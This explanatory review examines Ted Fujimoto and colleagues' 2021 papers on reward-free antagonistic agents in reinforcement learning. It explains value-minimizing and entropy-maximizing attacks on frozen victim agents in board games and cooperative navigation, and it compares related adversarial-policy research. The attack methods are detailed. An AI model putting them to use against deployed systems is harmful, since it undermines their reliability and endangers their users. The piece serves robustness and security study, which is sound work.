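# Ted Fujimoto's paper on antagonistic behavior in reinforcement learning

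## What did the paper set out to find?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. In *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) asked how much trouble a second agent could cause if its designer built it only to lower the first agent's prospects and had no access to the game's rewards. They concluded from their experiments that finding weak spots in a well-trained agent does not require those rewards, and that antagonism can be measured separately from wins and losses.

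One attack that works without rewards is enough to show that rewards are unnecessary, even if an attack with them would work better. Counting only wins would miss some of an antagonist's effects, because an antagonist that loses every game may still prolong each one or hinder a group of cooperating agents.

The five authors, Ted Fujimoto, Timothy Doster, Adam Attarian, Jill Brandenberger and Nathan Hodas, all worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Fujimoto presented the paper on 8 February 2021 at the online Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in Games, part of that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-21). He was then a postgraduate research associate (PNNL, 2021). PNNL's staff page now lists him as a research scientist whose interests include multiagent learning, adversarial machine learning,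 and AI safety and security.

The workshop was about games. In the call for papers, *CFP*, Lanctot (2020) invited work on topics such as opponent modeling, tree search and the dynamics of learning, but did not list safety or security. AAAI-21 had a safety workshop on the same day, but the programme in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) does not include Fujimoto's paper.

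The games workshop did not treat its papers as archival publications, and this account of the February paper relies on the abstract that PNNL published. The detail comes from Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021), *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which the same five people posted that December. It tests the kind of antagonist described in the February paper alongside newer ones, so its numbers are not the February paper's results.

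### Learning to play a board game

Connect-4, one of three board games in the December paper, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to line up four discs wins. The *state* is the current board. An *action* is choosing a column. The *reward* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and moves before the end of the game earn nothing. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can involve chance, so on a given board it might choose the middle column 70 percent of the time and one of the neighboring columns the rest of the time.

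Because nearly every move earns zero, the agent needs some way to judge a half-finished game. The *value function* supplies it. This is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward it can expect from a given state onward, and Casper (2021), in *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition, which written out is:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

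Here E is the average over all the ways play might go from state s when the agent follows its policy, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step. The symbol γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a won board counts as 1. A position one step short of a certain win is then worth 0.9, and a position three steps short is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Because discounting makes a quick win worth more than a slow one, an opponent can lower an agent's value without beating it, by delaying the win.

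The agents in the December paper's board games learn by *deep Q-learning*. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. A neural network looks at the board and puts out one such number for each column. After a move, the learning algorithm compares the network's number with a better-informed one:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The target is the reward from the move plus the discounted value of the best action a′ on the next board, s′. The algorithm adjusts the network's estimate slightly toward this target. At first, the estimates are sensible only for boards at the very end of a game. Over many thousands of games, that information spreads back to earlier positions. During training, the agent sometimes moves at random so that it sees boards it would otherwise miss. Once trained, it can play greedily, always choosing the column with the highest estimate.

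A game with two learning agents needs a slightly larger description, which researchers call a *Markov game*:

M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν))

S is the set of states. A_α and A_ν are the actions available to the attacker, α, and the *victim*, ν, which is the trained agent under attack. T gives the probability of each next state after the players act, and R_α and R_ν are the players' reward functions. In Connect-4, one player's gain is the other's loss, so R_α = −R_ν.

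The December paper holds the victim's policy fixed while the attacker learns. Because the victim always responds to a given board by the same rule, the attacker can treat the victim's replies as part of the environment, like the fact that discs fall to the bottom of a column. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem and can use ordinary methods, provided it has a reward to learn from.

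### The designer who does not know the reward

The February paper's abstract describes an "antagonistic human architect" who wants to build an agent that impedes a well-trained one but has no access to the environment's reward function. Fujimoto and colleagues described the same scenario more formally in December, with a victim that has its reward function R_ν and an attacker that does not get −R_ν. They wanted to assume that the designer knows as little as possible, because earlier attacks relied on information that a real attacker might not have.

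Fujimoto gave PNNL the example of someone building an antagonist to disrupt autonomous vehicles or delivery drones, and said that protecting against this was a long-term goal. The example makes it easier to accept the assumption that an attacker does not know its target's reward, since a stranger can watch a delivery drone fly but cannot see how its makers weighed speed against battery life in that reward.

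Board games fit the scenario less well, since anyone can see who has won at Connect-4 and the experimenter has to withhold the result from the attacker. This is a fair way to test whether the rewards matter, but it does not reproduce the position of an attacker who really lacks that information. It is also unclear how an attacker would get the victim's value, which the February antagonist tries to lower, since a drone does not broadcast it.

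In both papers the antagonism comes from the designer. A person wrote the hostile objective, and training found the tactics that served it. Fujimoto told the laboratory's news service that the February paper aimed, among other things, "to see how such behavior emerges from intelligent agents", but the agents did not turn hostile by themselves. Something closer to unplanned antagonism appears elsewhere in the literature, although the agents there were still only trying to win. Casper points to two groups who trained agents against one another in competitive games and found that they had to keep rotating the opponents, because an agent that always met the same one learned to exploit that opponent in particular.

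### What researchers knew by 2020

Research on such attacks began with image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make these classifiers give wrong answers by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In 2017 Huang and colleagues, and separately Kos and Song, showed that reinforcement learning agents that take in images also act badly when those images are slightly altered.

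This kind of attacker needs control over what the victim sees. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues considered this unrealistic for most real-world agents. A pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by walking around, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Adam Gleave also told the podcast host Daniel Filan that anyone who can already tamper with a robot's sensors has much easier ways of breaking it.

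In the experiments by Gleave's group at Berkeley, the attacker could only play the game against its victim. The group used four two-player games between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The victims were agents that a team at OpenAI had already trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps by self-play, which means practicing against earlier versions of their opponents. The Berkeley group froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3 percent of the victim's own training. The attacker could not look inside the victim's network. It received a positive reward at the end of each game it won and a negative one for a loss or a draw.

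In You Shall Not Pass, the trained attacker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal opponent. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in the penalty shootout behaved similarly and did not try to block the ball.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behavior would upset the victim by using opponents that moved at random or did not move at all. In You Shall Not Pass, these opponents won less than 1 percent of the time. They then blindfolded the victim by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blindfold raised a normal opponent's share of wins from 47 to 78 percent, but the blindfolded victim won 99 percent of its games against the adversarial opponent. This is good evidence that the adversarial opponent had been winning through what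 the victim saw, since it hardly did anything physically.

The attack worked less well in some settings. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent, less than the best normal opponents managed. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joints to arrange. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they thought an attacker does more damage when it controls more of the victim's input. However, Gleave conceded to Filan that four-legged robots are also harder to knock off balance.

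Retraining helped for a while. After the group trained the runner in You Shall Not Pass against its attacker, that attacker's share of wins fell from 87 percent to around 10. They then trained a new attacker against the improved runner. The new attacker won at least as often as the old one had, but it had to trip the runner instead of confusing it.

The victims in the paper cannot learn from their defeats, which raises the question of how much those defeats show. Gleave had some sympathy for the victims. He told Filan that if someone could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that made him do something incredibly stupid every time. The paper defends fixed victims as realistic because engineers who build safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that it cannot pick up new faults after the tests.

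These results left the PNNL group with a well-supported method and an obvious assumption to remove. In his thesis, written a few months after the February workshop, Casper describes the usual method as freezing the victim, then training an attacker whose reward is roughly the negative of the victim's. He counts the February paper among the works that use this method, though it follows the method only as far as training an agent to make a particular victim fail. The assumption is that somebody knows the victim's reward or can at least tell the attacker when it has won, as in the robot games.

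The choice of games also changed what an attacker could do. Gleave suspected that his attack would be hard in very simple simulated worlds where each agent is a point, because the attacker would control only two coordinates. The December paper uses a world of that kind, along with its board games. A Connect-4 player has no limbs to move and at most seven legal moves per turn, so it can do harm only through the positions it steers the game into.

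Fujimoto had been working with the older idea of an antagonist only weeks before. *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (Dowling, Fujimoto and Hodas, 2020) proposed experiments on whether a group of learning agents settles into stable behavior when one of them is hostile. The hostile agent's objective was the negative of its victim's, so defining it required knowing what the victim wanted. In the February paper, the antagonist instead tries to minimize the victim's value over time.

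## How can an agent learn to harm an opponent without seeing the rewards?

In the February abstract, Fujimoto and colleagues gave the name *purely antagonistic behavior* to minimizing the victim's value over time instead of maximizing reward.

The December paper gives a formula for this. When the antagonist moves in state s_t and the game passes to state s_{t+1}, the antagonist receives

R(s_t) = −V(s_{t+1})

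where V is the victim's value function. The worse the victim's estimate of its prospects on the new board, the higher the antagonist's reward.

In Connect-4, the victim's value function might assign the new board a value of 0.8 if the antagonist drops its disc in column three, and 0.4 if it drops the disc in column five, where it blocks a row. If the antagonist plays column five, the program reads 0.4 from the victim's network and stores −0.4 as the reward, along with the move and the boards before and after it. Later, the program draws a batch of stored moves and adjusts the antagonist's estimate for this move slightly toward −0.4 + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the usual deep Q-learning target with −V in place of the game's reward. Because of the second term, the antagonist can learn to choose a move that leaves the victim's value high now if it leads to lower values later.

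An agent that plays to win Connect-4 has to wait for the final result, but the antagonist gets a score after every move. The antagonist can also gain from winning if the victim's value function assigns a low value to a lost board, but the formula does not make winning the goal.

When the victim is certain to win and its estimates are accurate, the formula can penalize the antagonist more for prolonging the game than for losing at once. Suppose, for simplicity, that the antagonist receives a penalty after every move. If it loses on the next move, the penalty is 1. If it holds out for five moves, the penalties are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which total about 3.3 after discounting at γ = 0.9. Under these assumptions, holding out leads to a smaller total penalty than losing at once only if the antagonist can make the game last at least 35 moves, so that the victim's value stays close to zero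 for most of it. The December antagonist still learned to draw out some of its games, so this did not ruin the attack.

### Value and the length of a game

A theorem in the December paper connects the victim's value to the time it needs to win. The theorem covers finite, deterministic games in which the players take turns, one player's gain is the other's loss, and no rewards arrive before the end. The victim has a fixed, optimal value function V*, always plays the move with the highest value, and goes on to win. If n is the number of moves left from state s to victory, and γ lies between 0 and 1, then

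n = log_γ V*(s)

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. A won board is worth 1. One move earlier there is no reward yet, so the board is worth γ. If a board i moves from victory is worth γ^i, the board before it is worth γ times that, or γ^(i+1). A board n moves from victory is therefore worth γ^n, and taking the logarithm of that value to base γ gives n. With γ at 0.9, a value of 0.59 means victory is 5 moves away, and 0.12 means 20 moves away.

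Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that an attacker who lowers the value of a winning victim makes the game longer. They therefore measured harm in board games by the average number of moves, assuming that an expert wants to win as quickly as possible. One of these games is Breakthrough, in which each player tries to get a piece across to the opponent's side of the board.

Fujimoto and his coauthors warned that average game length might fail as a measure in Go, where an artificial player may carry on until it has no moves left. The length of the game then depends mostly on the size of the board. In other games, the average can mislead because it combines the victim's wins and losses, while the theorem applies only to the wins. A quick defeat is at least as bad for the victim as a slow one, so a successful attack could shorten the average game.

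The theorem is correct, but it does not explain how an attacker could lower V*. In games of this kind, the optimal value normally means the value under best play by both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this the minimax solution, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. A V* of 0.59 then means the victim wins in five moves against the best defense. If the opponent plays that defense, the value rises to 0.66 after one move and 0.73 after two, and it rises faster if the opponent defends badly. The opponent cannot lower V* with any move, because V* is already the value against the opponent's best play.

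An attack therefore has to rely on errors, either in the victim's learned value function or in its choice of moves. The December victims probably made many errors of both kinds. The PNNL team trained each of them over 500,000 games against opponents that moved at random, after self-play had failed to produce agents that won consistently. A value function learned this way estimates the victim's prospects against random moves, so it is likely to be too optimistic against an opponent that blocks on purpose. Such an opponent could lower these estimates. But the estimates differ from V*, so the formula may not hold for them, and only experiments can show whether lower estimates go with longer games.

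### The access objection

The antagonist never sees the game's rewards, but it reads a number from the victim's network after every move. In December, Fujimoto and colleagues called this antagonist a type of "cheater" when they compared it with an attacker that knows less.

Besides being hard to obtain, an accurate value function reveals the rewards it is built from. In a deterministic game, a victim that plays its best move has V(s) = r + γV(s′), where r is the reward for that move. An attacker that knows γ and both values can therefore calculate r = V(s) − γV(s′), so hiding the reward function from it conceals very little. The February abstract claims only that "direct access" to the rewards is unnecessary, which is true, but the value function gives this antagonist very good indirect access.

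The authors' answer in December was to replace the value function with something that an outsider can watch, namely the victim's actions. Their new attacker tries to maximize *victim entropy*, a measure of how evenly the victim's policy spreads its probability over the available actions. If p_i is the probability of action i, the standard (Shannon) entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

A victim with two possible moves has an entropy of 0 if it always makes the same one, 0.47 bits if it makes one of them 90 percent of the time, and 1 bit, the maximum for two moves, if it is equally likely to make either. For the board games, the PNNL team used a variant called Rényi entropy of order 0.5, which gives more weight to rare moves. It also ranges from 0 to 1 bit for two moves, but it is 0.68 bits when the victim makes one move 90 percent of the time.

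With entropy as its reward, the attacker learns to steer the game toward positions where the victim's choices are spread out. Fujimoto and colleagues reasoned that as a player gets close to winning Connect-4, fewer moves lie on the shortest path to victory. A good player's entropy should be low there, so an attacker that keeps the victim's entropy high will avoid these positions. They added that nobody would want an autonomous car surrounded by people to give "stop" and "go" the same probability.

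The method works only where high entropy goes with low value. Fujimoto and his coauthors named rock-paper-scissors as an exception, because choosing evenly among the three actions is the best policy there. A more general problem is that entropy rises whenever the choice hardly matters, in won positions as well as lost ones. A victim so far ahead that every move wins may rate its moves almost equally, and an attacker that sought out high entropy there would be helping the victim. The researchers knew of no theory that adequately explained how entropy affects several interacting agents.

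### From watching to attacking

In some of the December experiments, the attacker still had the victim's exact action probabilities, which the program calculated from the victim's Q-values. The full algorithm does not use these probabilities and has three phases.

During *exploration*, the attacker plays against the fixed victim and receives the entropy of its own policy as a reward, which keeps its play varied. It then keeps playing with the learned policy to *collect data*. In the board-game experiments, the program stored 100,000 transitions, each made up of a board, the attacker's move, the next board and a reward. It also recorded a million of the victim's moves and counted them separately for each board. If the victim made the same move nine times out of ten on a board with two possible moves, the estimated Shannon entropy of its moves there would be 0.47 bits.

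In the *planning* phase, the attacker stops playing and learns only from the stored transitions, using a batch version of deep Q-learning. Its reward for each board is the estimated victim entropy. Boards on which the attacker never saw the victim move get a reward of −1, so that it learns to avoid them.

Counting the victim's moves is a simple way to estimate entropy, but a board that comes up only once always gets an estimate of zero because the attacker has seen only one move there. The reward therefore depends partly on how often the attacker has visited a board. The problem is worse with a greedy victim, which the game-length theorem assumes, because it always makes the same move on a given board unless two moves tie. Without ties, its observed entropy is zero everywhere, however long the attacker watches, so the algorithm needs a victim that varies its moves on the same board.

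The paper takes an optimality guarantee for this procedure from research on reward-free exploration. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), an agent explores without rewards, then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) developed a version that explores by maximizing entropy in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*. With enough recorded games, the resulting policy scores within 3ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − p, where ε and p are the error and risk of failure the designer will accept. Because this holds for any reward function, Fujimoto and colleagues could use the victim's estimated entropy as the reward.

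The guarantee is that the attacker will come close to the highest achievable total of estimated entropy, not that this entropy harms the victim or that the attacker will win. The December algorithm also does not meet the guarantee's conditions. Zhang and colleagues maximize entropy over all combinations of states and actions, so that their agent visits them as evenly as possible. The December attacker maximizes the entropy of its choice in each state. This is easier to do but weaker, because an agent that chooses at random in every state may still almost never reach some states.

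The experiments also use far too little data for the guarantee to apply. For entropy of order 0.5, the required number of games grows with the cube of H²SA/ε, where H is the length of a game, S the number of states and A the number of actions. A toy game with 1,000 states, 7 actions and 20 moves would require about 10²⁴ games at ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Such bounds are often very pessimistic, and an algorithm can work well with far less data than they require. Still, the guarantee cannot explain results from 100,000 stored transitions in games with vastly more states.

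### Other attackers that use the victim's value

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, made the opposite assumption, that an attacker knows the victim's rewards but cannot read its value function. They considered access to the rewards realistic because information about an environment is usually public. A substitute network learns from those rewards to estimate the victim's value, and the attacker then maximizes its own value minus the victim's. This builds on Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, who wanted an attack that would also work when one player's gain is not the other's loss.

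Gong and colleagues also gave the attacker a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They judged familiarity from a hidden layer of the substitute network, which should pick out the differences that matter to the victim. Their attacker won 7.3 percentage points more often than Guo's, averaged over six games. More than half of that gain came from a race between four-legged robots. Guo's attacker won 3 percent of those races, an attacker with a bonus based on the raw state won 10 percent, and the full method won 27 percent, so the extra information about the victim clearly helped there. But the method does not resolve the access objection, because it needs the rewards that the PNNL attacker is supposed to lack.

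Access was no problem for Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, because they controlled both agents. They worked at the game company Ubisoft and the Montreal research institute Mila, and wanted to train better computer opponents for video games. In their setup, a main agent improves by playing against *exploiters*, agents that learn to beat one frozen copy of it. Until the game ends, the exploiter's reward is

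R − αγ · max Q(s′, a)

R is the exploiter's ordinary game reward, and max Q is the main agent's estimate of how well it can do from the next state. α sets the weight of that estimate. If R were removed and α were 1, the formula would be almost the same as the PNNL antagonist's reward.

Bairamian and colleagues kept both terms and set α at 0.01 in Connect-4 and in their largest experiment. They argued that a frozen agent's value function will almost never be accurate about a new opponent that is learning to beat it. They also tried an agent that considered only the next board and gave the opponent's evaluation full weight. In tic-tac-toe, where the evaluation was exact, this agent did about as well as the Minimax Exploiter. In Connect-4, where the opponent searched only three moves ahead, it failed to learn and scored about −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1.

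This suggests that the PNNL antagonist needs a victim that makes mistakes and has a value function good enough to reflect them. The evidence is only indirect, because the PNNL antagonist does look beyond the next board.

Bairamian and colleagues also subtracted a constant from the negated value to keep the added reward at or below zero. When the exploiter is ahead, the main agent's value is negative, so negating it would otherwise give the exploiter a positive reward on every move. The exploiter might then get more reward by prolonging a won game than by finishing it.

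Their main result comes from *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. An exploiter counted as finished once it won 85 percent of its duels against the current main agent. In 24 hours, the Minimax version produced 11 generations of finished exploiters in each of three runs, while none of the three alternatives produced more than nine. The best main agent trained with the Minimax version won 66 to 80 percent of its duels against the best main agents trained with the alternatives.

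Two attacks from 2025 instead use substitutes for the victim's reward. In one of them, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) assumed that the victims' rewards are private and rewarded their attackers for visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victims and delays to their task. The attackers take no direct part in the contest. In a *StarCraft II* battle with eight marines on each side, they cut the victims' win rate from 95 to 8 percent. The delay signal resembles the PNNL team's use of game length. However, the designer must choose and weight the signs of failure in advance, and during training the attackers find out after each game whether the victims completed their task. The attackers therefore know what the victims are trying to do, even without knowing their exact rewards.

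*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the attacker's reward function. The model proposes several candidates, the program briefly trains an attacker on each, and a second language model uses the results to pick the best one before the next round. For simulated sumo, the rewards included bonuses for destabilizing the opponent. The attacker has no access to the victim's network, but it can see the victim's observations, and selecting a reward function requires each attack's success rate.

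Researchers who control the victim still use its value directly. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's expected value, and it attacks by removing some of the victim's legal moves. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) derives an adversary from an agent's own value function to make that agent more robust. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark, uses entropy in a similar way. It includes an attack designed to make a controller's policy more random, because small variations in movement can add up to unstable torques or missed contacts.

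*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that also uses the victim's value estimates, but pushes the victim toward actions with higher predicted reward. In some environments those actions are close to a safety limit, so the victim can become more dangerous while still doing well at its task. An antagonist whose only goal was to lower the victim's value would have no incentive to seek this kind of harm.

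## How much harm did the antagonists do?

All the measurements of damage come from the December paper, which compares the value-minimizing antagonist with several other attackers. The antagonist did best in Breakthrough, where it won about 40 percent of games against a victim that ordinary learning agents almost never beat. In the other board game, it won no more often than the ordinary agents did.

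### How the team tested the attackers

After 500,000 practice games against random opponents, the board-game victims beat them 95 to 99 percent of the time. Fujimoto and colleagues then trained four types of attacker against each frozen victim, with ten agents of each type and 100,000 games per agent.

Normal agents learned from wins and losses. The antagonistic value agents received the negative of the victim's value as their reward, and the entropy agents received the victim's entropy, which the program calculated from the victim's network. Move-maximizing agents received the number of moves they had made so far. To choose that reward, a designer needs to know that a greedy player of the game takes the shortest route to victory.

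The team tested each attacker after every 500 training games, typically with 100 test games. Both players always chose the move they rated highest. If every test game started from the same board, two such players would play the same game 100 times.

To vary the test games, the team began each one with the victim playing a random opponent. After each side had made five to ten moves, the attacker took over from the random opponent and played to the end. This probably put the attacker at a disadvantage, because it inherited a position from a random player, the only kind of opponent the victim had learned to beat. Every type of attacker had the same handicap, so it does not bias the comparison between them.

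### Breakthrough and Havannah

The team also trained victims for Connect-4 but reported attack results only for Breakthrough and Havannah. In Breakthrough, each side usually starts with 16 pieces, which move one step forward, straight or diagonally. In Havannah, players place stones on a hexagonal board and try to complete certain connected shapes, such as a ring or a line joining two corners.

| Attacker | Breakthrough wins | Breakthrough moves per game | Havannah wins | Havannah moves per game |
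|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 0% | about 21 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Antagonistic value | 40 ± 15% | 90 ± 5 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Move-maximizing | just under 20 ± 10% | slightly over 90 | about 40% | about 70 |
| Victim entropy | about 0% | more than 21 | 50 ± 10% | 64 ± 2 |

The value antagonist made Breakthrough games about four times as long. It must have done this by blocking or capturing the victim's pieces, because pieces in Breakthrough never retreat and it could not have stalled by moving one back and forth. If the count of 90 moves covers both players, each side made about 45 forward moves, or nearly three per piece.

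The normal agents were a weak comparison, which makes the gap between their win rate of zero and the antagonist's 40 percent less impressive. They lost nearly every game, so their reward was almost always −1 and gave them little information about which moves were better. Discounting should at least have taught them to lose more slowly, since a loss ten moves away counts as only −0.35 at the discount factor of 0.9 that the team used in a later test. Yet their games stayed at about 21 moves throughout training, so they had apparently learned very little. The result supports the claim that an attacker can find weaknesses without direct access to the rewards, but it doesn't show that rewards are a worse guide.

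A test by Bairamian and colleagues with the Atari game *Boxing* suggests that the frequency of feedback matters a great deal. In their version, the first fighter to score ten points wins. An exploiter that received a little of its opponent's negated value as well as the final result learned much faster than one that received only the final result. An agent rewarded for every hit it landed did better than both. The PNNL antagonist also received feedback after every move, but the team did not compare it with an agent that received game rewards as often.

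All ten entropy agents in Breakthrough learned to prolong their games, but they almost never won. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this the closest result to purely antagonistic behavior, because the agents were clearly not learning to win. The result also fits the February claim that researchers can measure antagonism separately from wins and losses. But the harm was slight, since the victim still won nearly every game and only had to wait longer.

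The long games also have a simpler explanation. The attacker receives entropy as a reward on every move until the game ends. Because entropy is never negative, the attacker has a reason to keep the game going whether or not the victim is in difficulty.

The entropy measure was also crude. The victim always played its top-rated move in the tests, but the program converted the victim's ratings into probabilities with a *softmax*, a formula that gives similar probabilities to moves with similar ratings. Under the standard softmax, two moves rated 0.9 and 0.7 get probabilities of 55 and 45 percent, even though the victim would always choose the first. High entropy might mean only that the victim had many legal moves.

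In Havannah, minimizing the victim's value gave no advantage in wins. The entropy agents' win rate was about ten percentage points higher than the others', but whether that difference is real depends on what the reported ± 10 means. If it is the spread among the ten agents, the uncertainty in their average is only about three points, and the difference is probably real. If it is the uncertainty in the average itself, the difference could easily be chance.

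The paper is inconsistent about whether the value antagonist lengthened Havannah games. In the main text, the authors report an average of about 70 moves, the same as for normal agents. In an appendix that plots each agent separately, they write that most of the value antagonists showed an increase and most of the normal agents did not. Both could be true if the increase was small, and the plots span only about 62 to 78 moves. Either way, the effect was much smaller than in Breakthrough, which makes it hard to accept the authors' statement that the value antagonist subverted its victim in some way in every experiment.

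The entropy agents made Havannah games shorter but won at least as often as the others. If game length were the only measure of harm, the most successful attackers in Havannah would seem the least harmful.

### Cooperative navigation

The third test, cooperative navigation, had no winner. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes the task, in which agents move around a simple simulated world and try to cover a set of landmarks between them. Each agent sees where the landmarks and the other agents are relative to itself. The PNNL team used three agents. Their best possible score was zero, and their reward fell as they got farther from the landmarks and each time they collided.

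The team trained three groups for two million time steps each. One group had three normal agents. Each of the others included an attacker that targeted one teammate, either by lowering its value or by raising its entropy. The team then let a normal group work together for 500 steps before replacing one member with an attacker from another group. They ran this test ten times for each attacker and also ran a normal group without a replacement. The attackers therefore faced new agents similar to their original victims.

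After the value antagonist arrived, the group's reward fell, then settled at about −14 ± 5. With the entropy agent, the reward kept falling until the end of the test and varied more and more between runs. The difference was so large that the paper includes a second plot with a logarithmic scale to make the groups easier to compare.

These results are hard to interpret because the PNNL team didn't test a harmless but useless replacement. Even if the new member did nothing, the other two agents would have to cover every landmark by themselves, and the reward would drop. Gleave and colleagues had ruled out this kind of explanation in their robot games by testing opponents that moved at random or stood still. The PNNL team could also have brought in a normal agent from a different group to see how much of the drop came from working with an unfamiliar agent.

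The algorithm in the paper's appendix raises a further doubt. As written, it feeds the attacker's own observation, not the victim's, into the victim's network. The value antagonist would then earn its reward by reaching places that the victim would rate poorly if the victim were there. It could do that just by wandering away from the landmarks. Similarly, the entropy agent would look for places where the victim would be undecided.

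The standard version of this world has no walls, so an agent could lower the group's reward indefinitely by continuing to move away. The team did not report where the agents went, so readers cannot tell whether the attackers disrupted their teammates or only moved away from them.

### Learning only from the victim's moves

In earlier experiments, the attackers without game rewards either read numbers from the victim's network or used knowledge of the game. Fujimoto and colleagues removed that access for the last experiment. The attacker learned from a fixed record of games. The attacker's reward was the victim's entropy, estimated from the victim's observed moves. For comparison, the team trained some agents with the game's real rewards and others with rewards drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1.

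In Breakthrough, the entropy attacker won close to 100 percent of its games almost from the start of training. By the end, the agents that learned from real rewards won about 40 ± 20 percent, and those with random rewards won about 10 percent.

This is much better evidence than the value antagonist's 40 percent that an attacker can succeed without rewards, because this attacker had neither the rewards nor a value function built from them. Other attacks that don't use the victim's own reward often still use some signal of success. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) substitutes a simple indicator of whether the victim completed its task or won, and the attackers trained by Peng and colleagues also learn the outcome of each game. In Breakthrough, the only reward is for the game's result, so the PNNL attacker had to learn without knowing the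 result. But this attacker used the entropy method introduced in December, so its success does not show that February's value-minimizing antagonist would work as well.

Fujimoto and colleagues said they had no clear explanation for the result, but suggested that wins were too rare in the recorded data for the other agents to learn from, since the exploring attacker had won less than 1 percent of its games. If those games were as short as the normal agents' games, the 100,000 recorded transitions would cover about 10,000 games and fewer than 100 wins, and even fewer if the games were longer. The entropy attacker, by contrast, had a useful number attached to almost every move.

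Frequent feedback probably explains some of the gap, but the earlier entropy agents also had a reward for every move, plus the victim's exact probabilities, and still won almost no games of Breakthrough. Something else must have helped the attacker that learned from the record. It might have been the more varied data from the exploration phase, or the use of the victim's observed moves instead of softmax probabilities.

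The comparison with real rewards also changed both the reward and the discount factor, which was 0.5 for the entropy attacker and 0.9 for the other agents. At 0.5, a reward five moves ahead counts for 3% of its full value, compared with 59% at 0.9, so the entropy attacker concentrated on the next few moves.

The entropy attacker received a −1 penalty for boards where it had never seen the victim move, which may also have helped it considerably. An agent that learns from a fixed record often overrates moves that the record does not cover, because it can't try them and find out that they are bad. The penalty discourages such moves, and the agents with game rewards did not have it. A fairer comparison would give every agent the same discount factor and penalty.

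Even a fair comparison could not show that entropy is a better goal than winning. A policy that wins nearly every game also earns nearly the highest possible game reward, so the agents with real rewards had a good policy available but failed to find it. The agents with random rewards won about 10 percent of their Breakthrough games, while the normal agents in the first experiment won almost none with real rewards. This is another sign that the normal agents had learned very badly.

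In Havannah, all three kinds of agent did about equally well. Fujimoto and colleagues thought the victim had never really learned how to win and was mostly guessing, so its moves revealed less. But if random rewards work as well as real ones, the Havannah test is no use for telling a good attack from a poor one. The victim may have been weak against any opponent that did not play like the random ones it had trained with.

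### Weak victims and simple games

In the February abstract, Fujimoto and colleagues called the victim "well-trained", but the December victims were much weaker than that suggests. They considered the Breakthrough victim stronger than the Havannah victim because normal agents almost never beat it but won about 40 percent of games in Havannah. They acknowledged that such rankings are uncertain, since in many games player A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A victim that loses nearly every game to one attacker still has a serious weakness, however well it does against others. The robots in the Gleave group's experiments had at least practiced against capable opponents.

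*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) tested attackers against better-prepared victims in a simulated football game. Each of the 20 victims trained for 25 million timesteps against a rule-based opponent, then for 25 million more against another learning agent. Attackers that could see the victim's value estimate and action probabilities did better than attackers that saw only the game (p = 0.006). Attackers that also saw the activity inside the victim's network did as well after 5 million timesteps as the ordinary attackers did after 50 million.

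The information that the PNNL antagonists used is therefore also useful against stronger victims. But all of these football attackers also learned from the game's rewards, so their results do not show that a strong victim's value or entropy can replace those rewards.

Fujimoto and colleagues listed three limitations. Their environments were much simpler than realistic ones, such as a driving simulation with pedestrians. They assumed perfect information, meaning the players could see the complete state of the game. They also lacked a theory of how entropy affects reinforcement learning.

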